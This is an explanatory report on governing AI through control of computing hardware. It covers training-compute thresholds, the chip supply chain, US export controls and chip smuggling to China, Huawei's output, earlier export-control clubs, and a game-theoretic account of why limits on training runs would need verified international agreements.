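# Controlling AI computing: whether it needs an international agreement, and how long one would take to negotiate

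## AI computing and what it would mean to control it

Companies train and run advanced AI systems on very large numbers of specialised computer chips. Few firms can make these chips, and each one is a physical object in a particular building, so governments could try to limit or supervise AI by controlling the chips. Researchers call the processing power "compute" and the practice of controlling it "compute governance". Governments already do some of this. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the European Union places legal duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Other proposals go much further. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes that states build the capacity to halt frontier AI development (work on the most capable models of the day) everywhere at once. Controls on chips would be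 among the main instruments.

### Chips, FLOP and thresholds

An AI chip is a data-centre processor specialised for the parallel arithmetic that large models need. Leading examples are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. The term excludes consumer graphics cards. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI hardware. Analysts often count chips in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100, which cost about $34,000 on its release in 2022.

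A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second and the size of a training run in total FLOP, which is also the measure that legal thresholds use.

The totals are far beyond what one chip can do. Leaked data reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100, for 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI puts that run at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which works out at about 2.4 million chip-days. At the same rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 11 million chip-days, or 31,000 years on a single A100. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 113,000 A100s. Newer chips are faster. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000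 of them, which scales down to about 20,000 for 10^26. A developer cannot make up for a small cluster by training for much longer, because Epoch AI finds economic reasons to expect that runs of more than about nine months are a poor use of resources.

A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a rule applies. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". President Biden's executive order on AI required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Regulators like these thresholds because training compute is a fair proxy for what a model can do, and developers know roughly how large a run will be before it starts.

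The proxy has weaknesses. A fixed threshold becomes outdated because training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, Epoch AI estimates. The first known model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. More compute also does not always mean a better model. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because the company focused on post-training, the further training that follows the main run, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*.

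A rule forbidding training runs above 10^26 FLOP would immediately restrict the largest developers. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the biggest runs of 2026 use about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, thirteen times the limit. Most other users of AI chips would stay far below the limit.

### The supply chain

The supply chain begins with lithography machines, which etch the circuits onto silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) uses these machines to make nearly all of the world's leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, from designs by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply most of the high-bandwidth memory that TSMC packages with each processor. In late 2025, Epoch AI judged this memory to be perhaps the tightest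 limit on chip output.

Finished chips go into data centres, where AI developers own them or rent time on them. Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

China's Huawei is partly outside this chain because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC. Its Ascend chips, which made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, come from a separate manufacturing chain. Any inventory of AI computing would go out of date quickly, because the capacity added each quarter is doubling about every nine months.

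### Why compute looks governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for controlling compute. AI's technical inputs are data, algorithms and compute. Once a dataset or algorithm is published, anyone can copy it almost for free, and nobody can withdraw it. But a chip has limited capacity, so work done for one user leaves less for others. Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties of compute make it feasible to control.

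AI computing is detectable because large-scale training takes thousands of chips in buildings that need heavy power supplies, cooling and permits. In 2026, detection works well for the biggest sites. Epoch AI tracks them through satellite imagery and permit records, but satellite images don't show what the chips inside are computing.

AI computing is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Keeping chips from crossing borders has proved harder. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's compute.

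Compute can also be measured, since an official can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth. This is still true of hardware in 2026, but training runs are much harder to measure. Outsiders often have to estimate a run's size from the model's test scores, and Epoch AI found that these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Finally, the supply chain is concentrated, so a government can act at a few points in it. This is still true in 2026, with Huawei as the main exception.

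Sastry and colleagues cautioned that controlling computing has limits and risks. Owners might hide data centres underground or inside other industrial plants, and developers might learn to spread one training run across many small sites. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, and some dangerous specialised models need little compute. Monitoring can expose personal data and trade secrets, and it can concentrate power in whoever does the monitoring. Sastry and colleagues therefore recommended leaving small-scale computing alone, and they disagreed about which controls would be desirable.

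### Four kinds of control

"Controlling compute" covers measures that vary greatly in how much they intrude on chip owners. The least intrusive is denying sales, where a government forbids suppliers under its authority to ship chips, or the machines that make them, to certain buyers. This requires neither access to the buyer's premises nor the buyer's consent. A supplier state that wanted to hold another country to the 10^26 limit could try to keep it below the roughly 20,000 modern chips that such a run requires. This is a crude method because it also blocks chips meant for harmless work and does nothing about chips that have already arrived. The median estimate of chips smuggled into China is about thirty times the number needed for such a run.

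Registering and locating chips requires more of the owner. A registry records who holds each chip and where. This shows which owners have enough hardware in one place to break the limit, but not whether any of them is doing so. The seller's government can make registration a condition of every new sale, at home and abroad. However, a rival state has to supply the entries for chips it makes for itself or bought before the registry existed.

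Monitoring use means finding out what the chips are doing. Cloud companies could report large computing jobs, or mechanisms on the chips could record enough about a job to establish its size without revealing the data or the model. An inspector could use these records to tell whether a job had passed 10^26 FLOP. A state can order this monitoring within its own borders, but in another state's data centres it needs permission or must rely on devices that the owner has strong reasons to disable.

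The most intrusive control is a cap on the number of chips an owner may hold or on the size of a training run. Sastry and colleagues discuss one way to build a cap into the hardware, by physically limiting the connections between chips so that they cannot work together in very large clusters. Any country can impose the 10^26 limit on its own developers by statute, but its rivals could then train larger models, which is a strong reason not to act alone. For the limit to hold everywhere, every state able to exceed it has to agree, and each will want to verify that the others are complying.

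Whether control needs an international agreement depends on the type of control. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, wrote that comprehensive and effective compute governance "inevitably means international compute governance". They are right about a worldwide cap. Denying sales doesn't require the buyer's government to agree, though several supplier states may have to act together. Whether registration and monitoring need an agreement depends on whose chips are involved.

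### Four kinds of arrangement

States can put any of these controls into effect through legal forms of varying weight. National law is the quickest to adopt, but a later government can undo it just as quickly, as happened to the Biden order.

A supplier club is a group of exporting states that coordinate their national export rules by political commitment, without a treaty. One example is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and "dual-use" goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. Its members decide by consensus which goods belong on common lists, and each member then applies national controls at its own discretion. The World Trade Organization (WTO) describes the decisions as politically binding. Because decisions require consensus, any member, including Russia, can block them. *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a Congressional Research Service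 briefing for the US Congress, refers to difficulties in reaching consensus within the existing export-control groups.

Governments can also make an informal or executive agreement. An informal agreement has political weight but no legal force. "Executive agreement" is a US legal term for a binding international commitment that the president makes without submitting it for the Senate's consent, as a treaty would be, according to Mulligan's *International Law and Agreements* (2023). Executive agreements are far more common than treaties, and presidents also often sign instruments that they intend to be nonbinding, according to The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments in the U.S. Foreign Relations Law Restatement*. Other countries have similar shortcuts. In an exchange of notes, for example, two governments send each other matching letters, and states often choose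 this method for its speed or to avoid going through a legislature, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*.

The most formal kind of agreement is a treaty. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which codifies the rules on treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. That definition includes binding executive agreements, although the word usually refers to more formal agreements that require ratification. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without that state's consent. If the United States and its allies wrote the 10^26 limit into a treaty and China stayed out, Chinese developers would face no more legal restraint than before.

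### Signature, ratification and entry into force

A treaty that requires ratification becomes law in stages, and the gaps between them matter for any limit on chips. Once negotiators have settled the text, their governments sign it. Signing signals that a state is willing to go on, but does not yet bind it to the terms. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed must not defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" before ratifying, unless it makes clear that it no longer intends to join. The state consents to be bound when it ratifies. The interval gives governments time to win approval at home and pass the laws they need.

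Entry into force is the date on which the treaty becomes legally binding on the states that have consented to it. The text usually sets the condition, often a fixed number of ratifications and sometimes ratification by particular states. If the text sets no condition, every negotiating state must consent first. Entry into force can take years. A United Nations conference adopted the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in May 1969, and the convention entered into force in January 1980. States can agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force.

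A treaty does not apply to acts completed before it entered into force, unless the parties intend otherwise. Under a treaty with the 10^26 limit, a developer could therefore finish a run of 10^27 FLOP between signing and entry into force without breaching the limit, although a state that encouraged a rush of such runs might breach its duty under Article 18. Buyers could use that period, and the years of negotiation before it, to stockpile chips, which means acquiring more than their current work requires because they expect a limit.

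Anyone planning to control AI computing therefore has to work out which controls one state or a few suppliers can impose alone and which need the consent of rivals. They also have to work out what institutions an agreement would require, how many years it would take to negotiate and bring into force, and whether buyers could defeat it by stockpiling chips first.

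## How far control can go without a treaty

A treaty limits only the states that accept it, which makes it an awkward way to restrain an unwilling rival. The case for doing without one rests on three premises:

1. A few firms in a few states make AI chips and the machines that produce them.
2. Those states can legislate over exports, and over resale from one foreign country to another.
3. Buyers have no adequate substitute for the chips.

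If all three hold, supplier states can decide who receives AI chips, and on what terms, without the consent of the buyers' governments. The United States has been trying to do this with China since October 2022. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) quotes Haydn Belfield, a researcher who has also proposed a treaty on chips, calling the US controls the beginnings of "a de facto non-proliferation regime".

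The first premise is sound, but the main firms are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so ordinary national law gives no single government authority over the whole chain. The supplier states must act together, or one of them must find a way to apply its rules to firms in the others, and the United States has done both.

### How the American controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. On 7 October 2022 it began requiring licences to send China advanced chips, computers that contain them and some chipmaking equipment (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). For the most powerful chips, BIS reviews licence applications with a "presumption of denial", meaning it refuses them unless there is a strong reason to approve.

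The 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market with slower connections. A year later BIS dropped the connection test, which brought both chips under control. It also extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits.

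Controls only on goods leaving American territory would miss most AI chips, because TSMC can ship chips from Taiwan to a third country without their entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule covers these chips. It applies US export law to a foreign-made item if the maker used certain American technology or software, or if the factory depends on equipment derived from them, as nearly all advanced chip factories do. A foreign firm that ignored the rule would risk penalties and the loss of American tools, software and maintenance.

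The United States used a version of this rule in 2020 to cut Huawei off from TSMC, and applied it to advanced computing chips in 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended it to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment. That version exempts equipment exported from Japan, the Netherlands and other countries that the bureau expects to run comparable controls, which gives their governments a reason to maintain those controls.

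The second premise is therefore largely true for the United States. American legal reach depends on foreign firms continuing to need American technology and on their governments tolerating American law.

### Bringing in the Netherlands and Japan

The October 2022 rules stopped American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research from supplying China's most advanced factories, but the Netherlands' ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron could still sell competing or complementary machines. The Dutch government had withheld permission to ship extreme-ultraviolet machines to China since 2019, so the United States and the Netherlands were arguing over the older deep-ultraviolet machines.

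Washington chose to negotiate with Japan and the Netherlands. President Biden met both prime ministers in January 2023, and officials from the three governments reached an understanding on 27 January but did not publish a text. Each ally then changed its own export rules without naming China as the target. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect on 23 July 2023, and the Dutch licence requirement followed on 1 September. The understanding came less than four months after the American rules, while matching controls took nine and a half months in Japan and almost eleven in the Netherlands.

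This was fast because only three governments had to agree and all three already had export-control laws that ministers could use. It still took long enough for Chinese factories to buy machines in the meantime. The alignment also remains partial, because four years after the first controls, China can still buy some of ASML's deep-ultraviolet immersion machines. A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would ban exports of all of them to China, according to McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

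### The attempt to allocate chips worldwide

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have gone much further. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide and divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners could obtain chips with few restrictions, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained shut out. Most countries fell in between, with a basic allowance of roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents each through 2027 and larger amounts for approved data-centre operators. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying those willing to accept security conditions.

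Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and partner governments. The rule was not formally repealed until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the current rules.

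The rule is the closest any state has come to rationing AI chips worldwide, and it required no treaty. The government abandoned it after only four months. The countries in the middle group had never agreed to their allowances, and a new president could drop the policy without asking other governments.

### The rules in December 2026

BIS rates a chip by its "total processing performance" (TPP), which multiplies its speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 and the H200, a later Nvidia chip with better memory, both score about 15,800. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips score more than twice as much.

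Since January 2026, US firms have been able to seek case-by-case approval to sell China chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below a set limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits a product's sales to China to half of its sales to customers in the United States. It also requires an independent American laboratory to test samples from each shipment, and the applicant to list any remote users headquartered in China or certain other countries. The Bureau still presumes that it will deny applications to sell faster chips.

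On 19 November 2026 BIS added a rule on rented computing. Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could often rent time on them in a data centre abroad. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or any of the arms-embargoed countries. Data centres linked into a single system count as one. Operators that already provide that much have 90 days to obtain a licence.

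Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s. At 40% of their rated speed, these would take about ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The limit is therefore low enough to stop a Chinese developer from renting a large training cluster at one site, if data-centre operators know who their customers are. A developer could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected sites, but training one model across them would be hard.

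The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. The proposed AI Overwatch Act would write part of the policy into law by restricting sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. McGuire expects it to pass by the end of the year.

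The US government can change these rules quickly because the law lets BIS issue export rules without advance notice or public comment. Both 2026 rules took effect the day they were published. A later administration can use the same power to loosen them just as fast.

### Chips that get through

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He wrote in his testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He did not say how many chips had reached China. The best public figure is still Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

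Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. McGuire, drawing partly on reporting by the *New York Times*, describes how it obtained its chips. In October 2023 the United States extended its controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later a newly incorporated Singaporean company took ownership of Megaspeed, and four days after that Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed ended 2023 with only $5.7 million in cash, but it secured the Chinese technology company Alibaba as its main customer, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips. Sellers did not need a licence because on paper the buyer was Singaporean.

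At the H100's release price, $1 billion buys about 29,000 chips, more than the roughly 20,000 needed for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Investigators have not yet established how many of Megaspeed's chips went to China. Huang testified that he had not believed the company was diverting any.

Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. One possible source was Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US restrictions. American sellers can supply Aivres without a licence because the controls do not forbid sales to Chinese-owned firms inside the United States.

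Criminal cases reveal only a small part of chip smuggling. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At the H100's release price, that is fewer than 5,000 chips, or less than 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled.

Smuggling has not come close to giving China equal access to AI chips, since the 660,000 H100-equivalents are about 3% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026 alone. But if the goal is to hold a rival below 10^26 FLOP, a state would have to stop almost all smuggling.

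### China's own chips

The third premise is that buyers have no substitute. Huawei is the obvious one, and Epoch AI has compared its output with Nvidia's.

| Estimates for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is much weaker, so their total computing power will be less than 4% of Nvidia's. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, does arithmetic at about half the speed of Nvidia's four-year-old H100. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

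The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will build about 430,000 of its 2026 chips with foreign memory that it had stockpiled or smuggled in by the end of 2025, and another 80,000 with newly smuggled memory. About 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and 750,000 will use a slower kind. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China is expected to produce in 2028, its output would rise to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

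Buyers in other countries cannot easily turn to Huawei either. In September 2026 the company put off selling its AI chips worldwide because demand in China exceeded what it could make (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and from that how much power the computers could draw. Moving fans and a plume of vapour suggested which buildings were running. Data on Huawei's chip sales indicated which chips were probably inside.

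Cottier and Bye estimate that the Horinger data centre in China has 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That makes it one of China's largest AI data centres. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

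How well the third premise holds depends on what the suppliers want to prevent. If Horinger ran a single job at 40% of its rated speed, it would take about 15 months to match the largest training runs of 2026, at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, and a run stops making economic sense after about nine months. The same site could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks, or in less than three months if the number of chips it has is at the bottom of the estimated range. Export controls have kept China well behind the leading American companies, but not below a fixed limit of 10^26 FLOP, which Horinger could pass without any smuggled Nvidia chips.

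The gap also depends on American policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. Washington has approved fewer than that. Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) reports that about ten Chinese companies were cleared to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. Together, these would provide nearly as much computing power as Huawei's whole output for the year. Very few had arrived by July, and Chinese customs was still blocking them in September, so the gap also depends on whether China accepts the chips it is offered.

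### What earlier supplier clubs achieved

Three governments can coordinate controls on a short list of machines through an informal understanding. For broader controls, exporting countries have usually formed groups, including four important ones during the Cold War and its aftermath.

| Arrangement | Starting point | First common rules | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCOM | US licensing of exports to Europe, March 1948 | Committee starts work, January 1950 | 22 months |
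| Zangger Committee | First meeting, March 1971 | Common list, September 1974 | 42 months |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | India's nuclear test, May 1974 | Guidelines, February 1978 | 45 months |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Decision to replace COCOM, November 1993 | Founding rules, July 1996 | 32 months |
| Chipmaking equipment | US controls, October 2022 | Dutch controls in force, September 2023 | 11 months |

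COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, is the nearest precedent for the controls on China. The United States and its Western European allies set it up to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc, and Japan joined in 1952. It had no treaty, but members kept common lists, and any of them could veto another's request for an exception. COCOM could not police companies or punish a member. In the early 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union machine tools and controllers for making quieter submarine propellers. The sales became public only in 1987, and national governments had to act themselves.

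The Zangger Committee, a group of nuclear exporters, grew out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty forbids its members to export specialised nuclear equipment to states without nuclear weapons unless international inspectors can check the material the equipment processes. It doesn't list the equipment, so the exporters met under the Swiss official Claude Zangger to write a list, and took three and a half years to agree on one. France, a major exporter, was outside both the treaty and the committee.

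India's nuclear test in 1974 persuaded the main exporters to form a wider club, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which included France. Its first guidelines covered nuclear equipment but left out most dual-use goods. Iraq bought many such goods for its secret weapons programme, and the group added controls on them only in 1992, after the Gulf War had exposed the programme.

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced COCOM after the Cold War, but its members cannot veto one another's sales, as COCOM's members could. It is poorly suited to controlling AI chips, because Russia can block changes to the common lists of controlled goods and Taiwan is not a member.

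The clubs show that exporters can coordinate for decades without a treaty. COCOM lasted 44 years. But the clubs took about two to four years to agree on their first rules, and none could compel non-members to follow them. The nuclear clubs governed what their members sold but did not stop members with nuclear weapons from building more.

### The San Francisco Declaration and China's response

In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, an agreement to protect AI supply chains. It is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply of chips and the materials that go into them. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists the partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Deccan Chronicle's *India,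 US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) also reports ten signatories.

The signatories agreed to treat protecting these supply chains as a shared task. The declaration provides for five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). That makes it weaker than COCOM, whose members had common lists from the start.

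The declaration also lacks the signatures of the Netherlands, home of ASML, and Taiwan, home of TSMC. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates did sign, and both matter as sites for data centres and as places through which chips might pass. Yet in the week Singapore signed, BIS began requiring American licences for advanced chips going there.

China is developing its own export controls. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, AI agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but exempt access through websites and apps, as well as technology that developers have already published. Like the American rules, it would restrict what other countries can obtain and leave domestic developers free to train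 larger models.

### Which controls this route delivers

The suppliers can withhold chips from China, and doing so has kept China's computing power to a small fraction of America's. But this cannot remove the hardware China already has or stop Huawei from making more.

The licence terms for H200s already partly provide for registration, since applicants must identify certain remote users and describe how the buyer will keep unauthorised users out. A government could extend such terms to every chip it licenses, but not to smuggled chips or those Huawei makes. China's refusal to let in H200s suggests that it might also refuse chips whose location had to be reported.

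Monitoring without a treaty reaches about as far as control does. The United States can attach reporting duties to chips that it licenses for use in Malaysia or Singapore, but not to Huawei's data centres. Satellite images of those centres reveal their capacity but not how they are used. Ansari points out that the export controls depend on checking how buyers use chips after the sale, yet provide no means of doing so. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its computing power unless sellers and cloud companies have to identify their customers.

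Export controls cannot cap training runs because they place no limit on the supplier's own developers. The American rules also have the opposite purpose. The January 2026 rule cites the need to maintain US "technological superiority" and forbids sales to China that would delay orders from American customers.

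## When a limit needs the consent of rivals

Export controls leave the supplier's own developers unrestrained, and a government that held back only its own companies would risk seeing foreign ones overtake them. The argument that a limit such as 10^26 FLOP needs an international agreement goes like this:

1. Each state benefits from restraint only if its rival also holds back.
2. Both states can build large data centres, so neither can impose restraint by withholding chips.
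3. Neither can find out what the other's data centres are computing without permission.

Each state therefore needs the other's consent to the limit and to the inspections that check it.

The United States and China fit this description fairly well. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher and Abecassis's team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. China's Horinger data centre is already large enough to break the 10^26 limit, and satellite images would not show whether it was. Most other countries have no AI chip industry, so the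 suppliers can still rely on export controls to limit them.

### A two-state example

Suppose that states A and B each choose whether to limit AI development or race. The table gives invented payoffs, with A's first.

| | B limits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A limits | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each choose whether to limit their AI computing or race, and a higher number means a better outcome. If B limits itself, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by limiting itself and 1 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B. They therefore both race and get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by limiting themselves. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises doesn't help, because each state would gain by breaking its promise.

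Inspections can change the result. Suppose inspectors catch a secret training run with probability p, and the other state then abandons the deal and races too. A state that cheats gets 4 if the inspectors miss the run and 1 if they find it, so cheating is worth 4(1 − p) + p on average, or 4 − 3p. Keeping the deal is worth 3, so the deal holds when p is at least one third.

That requirement is modest, but it rises with the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff were 10, inspectors would need to catch at least seven of every nine cheats. They would also have to catch them early, because finding a training run after it has produced a decisive advantage is little better than missing it.

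Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because a government thinks it would lose control of whatever it built. A then prefers to limit itself if B does, because 3 is more than 2, but still prefers to race if B races. Neither state wants to cheat on a deal, even without inspectors, but each fears being the only one to hold back. If A thinks B will limit itself with probability q, limiting is worth 3q to A and racing is worth 1 + q. A should therefore limit itself once it thinks B is more likely than not to do so. Mutual assurance is enough in this second game, and governments might provide it through public commitments or pauses that the other side can observe.

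Much of the disagreement about AI agreements is about what the two countries would gain by winning the race or lose by falling behind. Scher and colleagues consider superintelligence so dangerous that winning would be worth very little. The political scientist James Fearon doubts the value of winning for a different reason. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at a wide range of tasks, would not let a state safely attack a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, countries have less to gain from racing alone and less to fear from falling behind, which weakens the case for a deal as well as the case for a race.

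A government cannot be sure how its rival rates these outcomes. Even if it rates winning at only 2, its rival might rate it at 4. So negotiators would probably have to plan for the prisoner's dilemma, which would require inspections.

### Why arms-control deals are rare

States have mostly armed without agreed limits, which is puzzling if inspections can make a deal hold. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is because inspectors learn more than whether a state is cheating. An inspector who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. A deal therefore needs monitoring that reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

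Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing useful except whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The states could increase monitoring until cheating was no longer worthwhile. When inspections also reveal secrets, there may be no level of monitoring that satisfies both sides.

In the two-state example, suppose that completely open inspections would reveal secrets worth 4 points to the inspecting state, and that less thorough inspections would reveal proportionately less. A state that breaks the deal openly gets 1 from the race that follows, plus 4p from the secrets. It gains nothing by doing so as long as 1 + 4p is no more than 3, so p can be at most one half. Since p must also be at least one third to deter secret cheating, a deal is possible with p between one third and one half. But if the secrets are worth 8 points,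 p can be at most one quarter, which is too low to deter secret cheating, so no level of inspection works.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow him. The obstruction left other governments unsure whether Iraq had disarmed and contributed to the 2003 war.

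Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept broad limits without them. The great powers still agreed to limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. During the Cold War, most agreements between the superpowers covered weapons that each could monitor from outside. They accepted inspectors only in the rare cases where they thought the risk to their secrets was small, as in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

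These cases show that the problem recurs in very different settings, but not how often it is the main obstacle. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, such as opposition from hawks in the legislature. Coe and Vaynman reply that the hawks have something to object to because the other side so often won't accept adequate inspections.

### Applying this to data centres

Inspection is harder still when a technology has both civilian and military uses. Jane Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Military and civilian versions of AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors have to look closely to tell them apart. AI is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so close inspection reveals a great deal of other information. The record of earlier technologies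 suggests that these two traits hinder arms control when they occur together.

| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: US-Soviet limits in the 1970s, checked by satellite | Warships: limits in 1922 and 1930, without inspectors |
| **Military version is hard to recognise** | Nuclear fuel: inspectors work inside civilian plants | Anti-satellite weapons: US-Soviet talks failed three times between 1978 and 1989 |

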